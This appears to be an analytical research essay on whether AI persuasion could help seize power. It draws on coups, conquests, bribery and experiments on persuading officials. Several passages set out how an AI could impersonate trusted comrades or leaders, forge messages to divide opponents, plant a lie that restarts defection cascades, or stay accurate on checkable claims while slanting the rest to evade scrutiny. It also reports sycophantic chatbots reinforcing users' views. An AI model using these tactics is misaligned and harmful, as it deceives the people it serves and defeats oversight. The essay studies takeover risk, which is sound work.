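Japan shows how far a nation's purpose can change after a defeat. Its wartime schools taught children that the emperor was divine and that dying for him was an honour, and about three million Japanese died in the war. Yet the Allied troops who arrived in 1945 met almost no armed resistance. In May 1946, a poll by the newspaper *Mainichi* found that 70 percent of respondents supported a clause in the draft constitution renouncing war. The sample consisted of educated people and the occupiers were censoring the press, so some respondents may have hidden their real views, but Japan has kept the clause ever since.

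The Americans left Emperor Hirohito on the throne. On 1 January 1946 he publicly rejected the idea that he was divine, and the constitution that took effect in 1947 made him a symbol of the state. People could accept the new order without betraying the emperor, because he had accepted it himself. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and Robert Axelrod, argues more generally that changing how people understand a sacred value can help settle conflicts over it.

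The occupiers of Japan used a lot of persuasion, including new school textbooks and radio programmes about Japanese war crimes. They also controlled the government, supplied food, forced landlords to sell land to their tenants and stayed until 1952. We can't tell from one country's history how much each of these contributed. But the persuasion began after Japan's cities had burned and its armed forces had surrendered, and the emperor's cooperation gave it an authority that no American broadcaster had.

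People sometimes keep believing in a cause after it has been defeated. Soon after Islamic State lost Mosul, Atran's team interviewed Sunni Arabs in Iraqi camps for displaced people. Most had come to see the group's rule as brutal and corrupt. They still rejected democracy and wanted Islamic law in a caliphate, and no leader they trusted had told them that their faith now required something else.

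Time does not always weaken commitment. In 35 Spanish prisons, Atran and his colleagues asked inmates how attached they felt to their group and how attached they had felt when sentenced, almost five years earlier on average. Gang members reported that their attachment had weakened, but jihadists reported no change. The inmates were answering from memory, and some jihadists may have been too proud to admit doubts. Fusion can fade in other settings, as the title of *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* indicates.

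### Could an AI pass as a comrade?

Telling people they have been defeated doesn't defeat them or make the years pass faster. Peer pressure is easier to fake, because it depends on what people believe their peers think. A leader's authority also works through words, if followers think the words are his. An AI might therefore have more influence on fighters by imitating people they already trust than by arguing with them.

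Kurdish politicians who had visited Öcalan in prison read out his call for the PKK to disband, and he repeated it in a video that July. The PKK could have checked a forged message through the same visitors, so a forger would have had to deceive them too, or recruit them. Öcalan otherwise looks easy to imitate, because his followers had hardly heard his voice for 26 years and an AI could have copied his style from his many books.

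Ordinary comrades are easier to invent, but a persuader who wants to fake a shift in the group's opinion needs many of them, which makes the deception hard to sustain because the risk of exposure grows quickly with their number. Suppose each fake comrade has a 1 percent chance of being exposed in any month, independently of the others. A single one has a 79 percent chance of lasting two years (0.99 to the power of 24). If an AI runs 100 of them, the chance that none is exposed is 37 percent over one month and about 0.2 percent over six months. After the first exposure, the group would start checking everyone else.

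Mark Kennedy, a British police officer, spent seven years undercover among environmental activists before they exposed him in 2010. He could turn up at protests and share the activists' risks, which an AI can't do. If fusion comes from suffering together, an AI talking to fighters by phone will struggle to earn the trust they have in the people beside them.

An AI would have a better chance in a movement whose members know one another only online. It could also take over a real member's account and use years of old messages to copy his jokes and memories. The deception could last until someone met the real member in person. A group that fears such impostors can go back to couriers and face-to-face meetings, as Osama bin Laden did to avoid surveillance. That would slow the group down but put its members largely out of the AI's reach.

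## Historical cases of divide and rule and elite defection

Even if an AI can't pass as a fighter's comrade, it may not need to, because leaders depend on a limited number of people. If enough of them stop obeying, what everyone else believes may not matter much. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues call the smallest group whose support keeps a leader in power the winning coalition. In a democracy it may include millions of voters, while a military dictator may need only a dozen generals and police chiefs. Leaders with small coalitions tend to keep them loyal with private rewards, such as money and jobs, instead of good policies.

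A persuader might therefore succeed without mass support. It could cause elite defection, in which officials, commanders or allies a leader depends on withdraw their support. Or it could divide and rule, keeping or gaining power by preventing opponents from acting together.

### How rulers keep their opponents apart

The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) that citizens have to act together to enforce limits on a ruler's power, and that the ruler can often stop them by treating some of them better than others.

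*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) tested his idea in a laboratory game with one leader and two other players. The leader can take 6 units from one player. Half of that disappears, and the leader gives 1 unit to the other player and keeps 2. The players can stop the theft only by resisting together, and resisting costs them something even if it works. The favoured player profits from the theft and so has no material reason to resist, and the victim, who can see this, gives up too. Together the players lose 5 units, even if neither thinks the leader had any right to take them.

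Weingast thought that people who repeatedly face the same ruler might learn to defend each other. But repetition also lets the ruler punish favourites who resist. When Cason and Mui kept changing the groups and allowed no communication, leaders stole about 92 percent of the time. When the groups stayed together, leaders still stole at least half the time. In nine of the repeated games where theft became the norm, only the favoured player had resisted the first theft. In eight of those nine, the leader made that player the next victim. Hiding the resister's identity from the leader raised the rate of joint resistance from 8 to 25 percent.

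Private messages also helped, even though nobody had to keep their word. When both players said they would resist, they did so together 48 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the version of the game. When the favoured player didn't promise to resist, they almost never did. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that letting players write freely instead of sending restricted signals increased successful joint resistance from 15 to 58 percent.

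These players risked small sums and had no history of friendship or betrayal. Still, the results suggest that a ruler could use AI to divide people without persuading them of anything. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, leaders who could read the messages used them to choose whom to rob. An AI that read everyone's messages could choose targets across a whole country, and people who knew about it would be less willing to confide in each other. An AI that forged messages could also make real promises harder to trust.

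Bribes can divide people even if the ruler never pays them. In a 2004 paper, Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier modelled rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko, who plundered Congo for three decades. One group in the model considers removing the ruler but needs another group's agreement. The ruler can respond by taxing the first group heavily and giving the money to the second. The first group foresees this and stays quiet, so the country looks calm and no money changes hands. The strategy works better when the ruler has foreign aid or mineral wealth to spend, and when opponents care little about the future. A persuader could exaggerate how much the ruler would pay, but a ruler with an empty treasury would struggle to keep up the bluff for decades.

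### Ten commanders

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) shows, as Kuran's model of revolutions does, that a small change in one person can decide whether a whole group acts. Each person in the model has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten commanders are thinking about abandoning a ruler. One will defect alone, another once one colleague has defected, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other nine. The first commander's defection prompts the second to defect, those two prompt the third, and eventually all ten defect.

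If the second commander becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first still defects but nobody follows. The ruler loses one commander instead of ten, although the other nine are as disloyal as before and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If the sixth commander had become more cautious instead, five would have defected. An outsider who can't observe the thresholds can't predict which commander's caution will matter.

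Knowing the general mood of the army doesn't help much either. Suppose the ten commanders are drawn at random from a large officer corps in which every threshold from 0 to 9 is equally common. There is a 35 percent chance that nobody will defect, a 13 percent chance that exactly one commander will, and a 24 percent chance that all ten will.

A single lie could restart the stalled defections. After the second commander becomes more cautious, two commanders are each waiting for two others to defect. If someone convinces one of them that a second colleague has already defected, he defects too, which makes the lie true, and the rest follow in turn. The same lie would not persuade the commander who is waiting for nine others. An AI with access to private messages might guess these thresholds better than a human spy could, but officers have good reason to hide disloyal thoughts and may not know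 what they would do until they face the choice. They can also check with each other, and an officer who discovers the lie may report it to the ruler.

Granovetter's example also assumes that everyone's actions count equally. He describes a man who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. If 48 of 100 people are rioting and he weighs them equally, he stays out. But if he counts friends twice and 15 of his 20 friends are among the rioters, the share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and he joins. Similarly, news about an old classmate may matter more to a commander than news about several strangers.

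Real people also follow their thresholds less consistently than the people in Granovetter's model. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes acted a little earlier or later than their thresholds implied. This inconsistency made the outcome easier to predict, because someone usually acted early enough to bridge a small gap between thresholds. The effect was much stronger in larger groups, so a crowd of thousands may be more predictable than a group of ten generals.

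### Coups

The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks military coups work much the same way. For *Seizing Power*, he assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that officers mostly support whichever side they expect other officers to support, because they and their soldiers could die if they choose the losing side. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

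On this account, public opinion is a poor predictor of whether a coup will succeed. In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, the reviewer admits, after hearing from Singh, that it was a mistake to have argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule.

Words seem to have mattered a great deal when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in Moscow in August 1991. The hardliners had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes how Yeltsin's side portrayed the hardliners as feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The hardliners came to doubt that their soldiers would obey them, and they cancelled their attack on the parliament.

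Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory, but objects that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in detail took place in Ghana. He also thinks officers' beliefs about who should rule affect what they find credible. In July 1944, German plotters assured fellow officers that the whole army had joined them, but hardly anyone believed this after learning that Hitler was still alive. In Tokyo in 1936, rebels had sympathisers among the generals but lost after the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that plotters in Ghana in 1967 gained control of the messaging but failed when loyal officers arrested them.

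Controlling the news during a coup has also become harder. Turkish plotters seized a major television station in 2016, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the country by mobile phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. An AI could produce a convincing announcement that the army had changed sides, but the government could answer it within minutes. The announcement would be most useful where officers already doubted the government and could not quickly check the claim.

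### The local allies of Cortés and Pizarro

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, uses the Spanish conquest of the Americas to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can defeat a much larger society. He points out that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and by 1521 had overthrown the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers.

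Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' technology was better than their enemies', but not by enough to explain their success. He attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had learned from earlier conquests. An AI might therefore need only as large an advantage over its opponents as Cortés had over his, and would not need the ability to persuade anyone of anything. It could advise one human faction in a war against the others and end up ruling through the people who obeyed it.

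Many historians would object to the premise that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. An article from Oxford University Press (2021) calls it a myth, because tens of thousands of Mesoamericans fought, guided and translated for the Spaniards. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of the attacking army.

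These allies had their own reasons to fight. The state of Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and it fought Cortés too before deciding he was more useful as an ally. Cortés claimed to have devised the alliance himself, but the historian Matthew Restall disputes this, according to the study guide SuperSummary. Restall also renames the conquest "the Spanish-Aztec War", a name that The New York Review of Books notes gives the losers an active part in it. Noticonquista (2021), a Mexican history project, traces this newer approach to the 2007 book *Indian Conquistadors*. It also mentions earlier research on the Cañari, an Andean people, many of whom sided with the Spaniards against the Incas.

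Most of Cortés's army came from local peoples who already resented the Aztecs. They wanted Spanish horses, steel and cannons on their side, and they hoped to gain plunder and an end to Aztec domination. Cortés still had to find out who resented whom and negotiate with them, which he did with the help of Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and the Aztecs' language. The Inca were also divided when Pizarro arrived, at the end of a civil war. He gained control over the emperor by inviting him to a meeting and ambushing him, which took guns and cavalry as well as deceit.

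Disease helped both men. Smallpox killed an Aztec emperor in 1520, and an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor whose death led to the civil war. After readers pointed this out, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might only be possible in times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he explained that he had based the original essay on Wikipedia articles and was now reading a 19th-century history, which long predates most of the research on Indigenous allies. His better counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from plague or civil war, though holding ports is a much smaller achievement than ruling an empire.

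The conquistadors had some major failures, though Kokotajlo thinks these were few and so denies that he picked only the successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The Maya were more divided than the Aztecs, but this made them harder to conquer, because they had no single emperor to capture and no large empire with discontented subjects to recruit.

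Part of the argument holds despite the historians' objections. Tlaxcala's leaders used the Spaniards for their own purposes, but their descendants still lived under Spanish rule. People who accepted an AI's help against a rival could make the same mistake for equally sensible reasons. But the conquest is weak evidence that persuasion alone would be enough. The Spaniards kept control partly because ships brought more settlers and epidemics killed most of the native population over the following century. An AI would need some equivalent source of strength to stay in charge after its allies had won.

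### Bribes in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, relied mainly on money. He bribed judges, politicians and television owners, and kept receipts and secret videos of the payments. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used these records in a 2004 study to estimate how much each group was worth to him. A television owner typically received about 100 times as much as a politician, and a politician received somewhat more than a judge.

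How much Montesinos paid someone depended partly on how easily he could do without them. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 52 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed nine more for a majority. Montesinos could choose among the 68 other members and ignore anyone who asked for too much. But any major television channel could broadcast what he was doing to the whole country, so he needed all of them.

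A persuader would face the same difference. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. A persuader who needs any nine out of 68 people is almost certain to succeed, while one who needs all five out of five will succeed about once in 400 attempts. A more persuasive AI would help most in the second case, but even with a 70 percent chance of persuading each person, it would win over all five only 17 percent of the time.

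Montesinos had not bribed Canal N, a small cable channel. In September 2000 it broadcast one of his own videos, showing him paying an opposition congressman $15,000 to change sides. Other media picked up the story, and within ten weeks Fujimori had fled to Japan and Congress had removed him from office.

Force and existing loyalties also mattered, since Montesinos had the intelligence service behind him and many Peruvians credited Fujimori with ending hyperinflation and a guerrilla war. Montesinos did not need to be eloquent, however. An AI might have negotiated smaller bribes and kept secrets better, but it would still have needed the government's money.

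### Surrender deals in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan in 2021, the Taliban offered government commanders and officials safety, and sometimes money, if they surrendered. Elders often carried the offers. Some of the deals dated from early 2020, soon after the United States agreed to withdraw. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul nine days later. Between those dates, the governor of Ghazni surrendered the city in exchange for safe passage.

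The pace suggests a cascade like the one among the ten commanders. Each surrender gave the next commander another reason to think nobody would come to help him. Deals were also easier to arrange because families and tribes often had members on both sides.

Events made the Taliban's offers convincing. The Taliban had been urging Afghan soldiers and police to defect for years, but whole provinces gave up only once the Americans were leaving. SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction, judged that the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors was the most important cause of the army's collapse. American air strikes had fallen from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020. Many soldiers and police had gone months without pay, and some were short of food and ammunition.

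A brilliant persuader working for the Taliban might have sped up their victory by a few weeks. One working for the Afghan government would have had a much harder job, because it would have had to convince each commander that the others would keep fighting when he could see that they weren't.

### Iraqi commanders in 2003

Before and during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the United States used leaflets, broadcasts, emails and secret contacts to urge Iraqi commanders not to fight. American planners hoped that whole units would surrender together and later help to keep order, but this hardly happened. Officials announced early on that a division commander had surrendered, but he turned out to be a junior officer who had posed as the commander to get better treatment. Most of the soldiers who gave up went home.

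Accounts differ on how well the messages worked. After the invasion, American officials said that bribes had kept some commanders from fighting. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, wrote in 2010 that many officers had followed emailed instructions to park their tanks and leave. But American airstrikes on tanks also gave officers good reason to abandon them, and, as with the Gulf War leaflets, there was no control group.

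Saddam Hussein had made it difficult for officers to defect together. Because he feared a coup, he restricted contact between commanders of neighbouring units and had security officers watch them. The commanders had no safe way to find out who else was willing to act, like the players in Cason and Mui's game who couldn't exchange messages. Many deserted separately, and few brought a unit with them. The same restrictions made it harder for the army to coordinate its defence, which probably helped the Americans more than a few defecting generals would have.

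In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Baghdad fell in three weeks, mainly because of military force. Payments to Iraqi officers may have helped, but there is little public evidence for this. Better messages might have persuaded more officers to give up, but an officer who received one privately would not have learned from it what the others had decided.

### When soldiers refuse to obey

Security forces can also defect because ordinary people put pressure on them. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. In a 2008 article, they reported that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if the security forces defected. They counted only large-scale breakdowns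 in obedience as defections.

The factor of 46 applies to the odds of success, not the probability. If a campaign had a 10 percent chance of success without defections (odds of 1 to 9), multiplying the odds by 46 would raise its chance to about 84 percent. Some of the causation must also run the other way, since soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that already looks doomed.

Larger campaigns were more likely to win over soldiers, partly because more soldiers knew someone in the crowd. When Serbs rose up against Slobodan Milošević in October 2000, many police officers disobeyed orders to use force against the protesters. Chenoweth reports that one officer said he disobeyed because he knew his children were there.

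Singh, by contrast, thinks that civilians rarely affect the outcome of a coup. Both findings can be true, because a coup may be over before most people hear about it, while a protest campaign can last for months. An AI could help protesters organise, or tell soldiers about real protests that the government had hidden from them. Convincing police that a crowd had gathered would be much harder if they could see that the square was empty.

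### After the leader falls

People who change sides for money or safety can change back. The Spanish made Manco Inca a puppet ruler, but he escaped in 1536, led a huge rebellion and nearly retook the Inca capital. From 2007 the United States paid around 100,000 Iraqis, many of them former insurgents, to fight al-Qaeda. The Iraqi government later did not give many of them the jobs or pay they expected, and some joined Islamic State.

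Whoever wins power then has less need for the people who helped. Potential defectors know this, so they have reason to doubt promises about how they will be treated afterwards. The Taliban announced an amnesty when they took Kabul, but the United Nations documented at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces in less than two years. Iraqi officers who stayed at home during the invasion in March 2003 lost their positions in May, when the American administrator, Paul Bremer, dissolved the army. People who receive similar offers later will remember such cases. A leader can make promises more credible by letting allies meet and jointly punish a broken promise, but allies who can do that can also replace the leader.

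Exposure can unite a divided opposition, as the video did in Peru. Weingast discusses an older example from England. The Tories normally supported the crown, but James II attacked their interests as well as those of their Whig rivals. The two parties cooperated against him, and in 1689 they agreed on limits on the crown that both would defend. If rebels discovered that an AI had forged the insults that split them, they might similarly decide that the forger was a bigger threat than their old rivals. But they might stay divided, since a forged insult can lead to killings that people don't forgive.

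Even a successful takeover leaves the new ruler without legitimacy. The Americans defeated Iraq's army in three weeks and then fought insurgents for most of the next eight years. A small winning coalition may be enough to seize a capital, but a government also needs taxpayers, teachers and police officers to cooperate every day, and they may only acquiesce.

Acquiescence can last a long time if the ruler keeps dividing everyone who might organise against him. Mobutu did this for more than 30 years by buying off rivals, dismissing them and buying them off again. When rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda advanced across the country in 1996 and 1997, most of his badly paid soldiers fled instead of fighting for him.

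## Studies of persuading individual decision-makers

A ruler like Mobutu depends on ministers and generals, who know more about politics than most voters and have staff to check claims. But they are busy, and many rely on other people's summaries.

### Officials and the public compared

Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis covered experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups' responses differed detectably in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12 percent. On the face of it, officials are about as easy to persuade as anyone else.

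*Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) confirmed the result but found a problem with interpreting it. Only 28 of the treatments had a detectable effect on the public, and only 30 on the elites. If a message moves nobody, the two groups will respond alike. Of the 30 treatments that moved elites, 63 percent had a detectably different effect on the public. That figure is probably too high, because many elite samples were small, and only unusually large effects can be detected in a small sample. The experiments show that officials can be persuaded, but not whether they are harder to persuade than voters.

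### Information that officials could use

Brazilian mayors were quite open to evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. On average, they would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn what a real study had found. Those who learned the result generally moved their guesses towards it, but about a quarter didn't change them.

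A second experiment measured what governments did. The researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818 at a convention, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent attended. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities sent such letters 15 to 24 months later, and attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, the gain was about 4 points.

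The effect lasted longer than almost any effect of campaigning on voters, partly because a tax office that has started sending letters can continue even if the mayor forgets why. It was also an easy case, because the letters are cheap, bring in money and put nobody at risk of prison for sending them. In addition, an organisation that many of the mayors' governments belonged to ran the session.

Legislators also respond to news about what their voters want. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators became much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2015) found evidence that they had shared the information with colleagues, which made the total effect about twice as large as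 first reported. An AI might therefore influence legislators it never talks to. It could also send legislators thousands of emails forged to look as if they came from constituents, though a legislator who commissioned a poll would find out.

### Evidence that officials disliked

Politicians are much worse at using evidence that contradicts their views. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave Danish city councillors made-up parent satisfaction figures for two schools. One had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones (77 percent satisfied), and the other had 47 and 9 (84 percent). When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three quarters of the councillors correctly identified the school with the higher satisfaction rate, whatever their politics.

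Then the researchers labelled one school public and the other private, invoking a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84 to 98 percent of councillors chose correctly when the figures fully supported their views, but only 38 to 61 percent did when the figures fully contradicted them. Giving councillors five sets of figures instead of one did not reduce the bias, and increased it in one of two comparisons.

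This is a reason not to assume that an AI could persuade a politician by presenting many facts, as it seems to do with members of the public. But Danish citizens showed a similar bias in the same experiments, and chatbots, which can answer objections as a table of figures can't, have persuaded many ordinary people who disagreed with them.

Having to defend a decision may make politicians more stubborn. In a related experiment, Danish councillors relied more on their existing views when they knew they would have to justify their answer to someone who disagreed. The same requirement seemed to make members of the public rely on their views less. The effect on politicians came from the experienced ones, who may have learned to treat a request for reasons as a debate to win.

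Politicians are easier to persuade when an adviser suggests what they already want. In five experiments by Curtis Bram, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. Those who saw their opponents as especially threatening were among the most willing. An AI working for an aspiring autocrat might therefore exaggerate the threat, although the experiments don't show that changing people's fears would change what they do.

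### An adviser that is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI tries to make her falsely believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She listens to the AI because she once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Half a dozen sources seem to agree about the adviser, but all of them trace back to the AI. Over a month, her chief of staff mentions that he is often absent, a think tank report criticises his record, and constituents write in to demand action on issues he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for the evidence in his favour, it gives her the weakest it can find.

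She already trusts the AI in this story because of its record, so it never has to win an argument. Anyone who checks everything it produces works more slowly and falls behind rivals who don't. The essay's fairly modest claim is that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, but perhaps not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

Colleagues are much less useful as a check if they rely on the same AI system. Suppose each of three colleagues has a 50 percent chance of spotting a false claim. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all read the same AI's summary, they may either all spot it or all miss it, in which case all three will miss it half the time.

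Governments have made this mistake without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim depended almost entirely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up. Curveball was not unusually persuasive, and many who relied on his story never met him.

### How people respond to an AI's record

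*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people trust an AI more when it has a good record. In one experiment, people answered puzzles about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI always argued for the right answer with some people and always argued for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the person was very sure of.

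| What people learned after each conversation | Gave up their correct answer if the AI had always been right | Gave it up if the AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. People who found out the correct answers learned which AIs to trust, which made them easy to deceive once a reliable AI began to lie. Without this feedback, people hardly distinguished between an AI that was always right and one that was always wrong.

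In another experiment with feedback, a good record helped AI advisers much more than human ones. An AI that had always been right won the final disagreement 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. But the AI also won 83 percent of first disagreements, before it had any record, so reliability may mainly preserve the trust people start with.

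Participants were also poor at recognising deception. In the first experiment, people whose AI had always been wrong thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. An official who noticed that an AI's deceptive claim was false might therefore assume it was a mistake.

These results support part of the essay's argument and suggest how a disloyal AI could protect its reputation. It could be accurate about tomorrow's vote, which the official can soon check, and slant its advice about whether a colleague is loyal, which the official may never find out. However, the conversations were short, and the puzzles had nothing to do with the participants' careers or friends.

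Trust doesn't automatically change behaviour either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants said how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed it with an AI found their adviser much more trustworthy and convincing than those who discussed it with another participant. But they pledged £26 on average, compared with £28 after human advice and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

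The experiment doesn't test deliberate persuasion, because nobody had told this AI to push for a particular amount. When the researchers asked the AI itself how to split the £97, it gave all of it to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it suggested an average of £37, almost the same as the human advisers, because it accommodated the person it was talking to. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, also found that an AI framed its advice to favour people's first inclinations.

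An ordinary assistant may therefore encourage a minister's existing plans more than it changes them. But flattery could also make persuasion easier. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who found their adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative.

### AI advice in government

Officials already use AI systems. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The essay cites the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who announced in January 2026 that leading AI models would soon be on every network in his department. Neither example shows how often an AI's advice changed a decision.

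A reader who commented on the essay gave a clearer case of influence. Police in the English West Midlands supported a ban on fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, partly because of an earlier match in Britain that an AI had invented. Outsiders discovered the mistake after the ban, and the police chief lost his job. No one had designed the falsehood to persuade, but it influenced an official decision because it looked like ordinary research.

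Such lapses are common outside government too. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people with access to AI checked fewer facts and did worse when answering medical questions. In another experiment, people using an AI search tool to research products tended to accept the first answer they got.

### Rivals, outside sources and incentives

One reader of the essay objected that human technical advisers already exaggerate the threats they specialise in and have political biases, and that democracies survive this. The author replied that no human adviser can influence as many decision-makers at once, or control as much of what they read, as an AI could. The reader also thought the real danger was the temptation to defer to a very competent system, and that "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. That seems right for an AI whose influence comes entirely from its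 track record. Such an AI may not be a superhuman persuader, but the politician would be just as wrong about her adviser.

A second AI from another company could expose the first one's lies. According to the essay, this would probably not be reliable, because the two might collude, the second might not see the relevant documents, or the official might side with a favourite. Still, officials only need to notice a disagreement between the AIs in time to investigate it, not settle every one.

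People outside the system offer another check. The accused adviser in the essay's story has good reason to defend himself, and he has known the politician for years. A coalition leader also hears from party members, opponents and journalists. The AI would have to mislead these people too, or keep them away from the leader.

Officials' own incentives protect best against manipulation when a decision is plainly dangerous to them. Suppose an AI gives an official 1,000 recommendations a year and slants five of them. An official who thoroughly checks a random 5 percent has only a 23 percent chance of catching at least one slanted recommendation. But few people choose what to check at random. A minister will check advice to resign much more carefully than advice about a road, so an AI would have more success influencing many small decisions than one that obviously ends a career.

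### "AI psychosis"

Some people's beliefs have changed drastically during long conversations with chatbots. In August 2025 the *New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the theory was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it after Google's Gemini told him the theory was almost certainly false.

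Journalists and doctors call such cases "AI psychosis", though this is not an established diagnosis and some of the people may not have been psychotic. The cases are evidence that extreme changes of belief can accompany prolonged use of a chatbot. They get reported because they are dramatic, so we can't infer from them how common such changes are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT.

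The same problem makes it hard to identify the cause. In studies of the general population, roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in 2025, that would be about 175,000 new cases a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Becoming ill may also make people sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night. A chatbot that agrees with everything could well make a delusion worse, but showing this would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use one.

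These cases also provide little evidence about whether an AI could steer a chosen person. Nobody picked Brooks as a target or wanted him to believe in a mathematical theory. The delusion grew out of his own questions, and the general a persuader needs may not be among the people most susceptible to such a process. Deluded people also make poor allies. A minister who suddenly announced a cosmic mission would alarm colleagues, who might remove him before he could help the persuader.

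### What a general needs besides an argument

Changing sides is much riskier than sending tax letters. Suppose a general values a successful revolt at 100 compared with staying loyal, and values being caught after a failed one at −300. If p is his estimate of the chance of success, he will join only if

100p − 300(1 − p) > 0

He therefore needs p, the chance of success, to be above 75 percent. An AI might convince him that the ruler is ruining the country, which would make success more valuable to him. But even if it doubled that value to 200, he would need p to be above 60 percent.

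A believable promise of refuge abroad could help more. If it reduced his loss from failure to 50, he would need only a 33 percent chance of success, even if his opinion of the ruler didn't change. A payment worth 100, which he keeps whatever happens, would lower the requirement from 75 to 50 percent. His estimate of p depends largely on whether he expects other officers to join, as in Granovetter's model and Singh's account of coups.

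An AI adviser could influence all of these beliefs, and a general who had trusted it for years might accept its estimate of p. But he would still have good reason to ask for the money in advance, get his family out of the country and talk to the other officers himself. The AI's user would need money and a safe place to offer him, and the other officers would need their own reasons to join.
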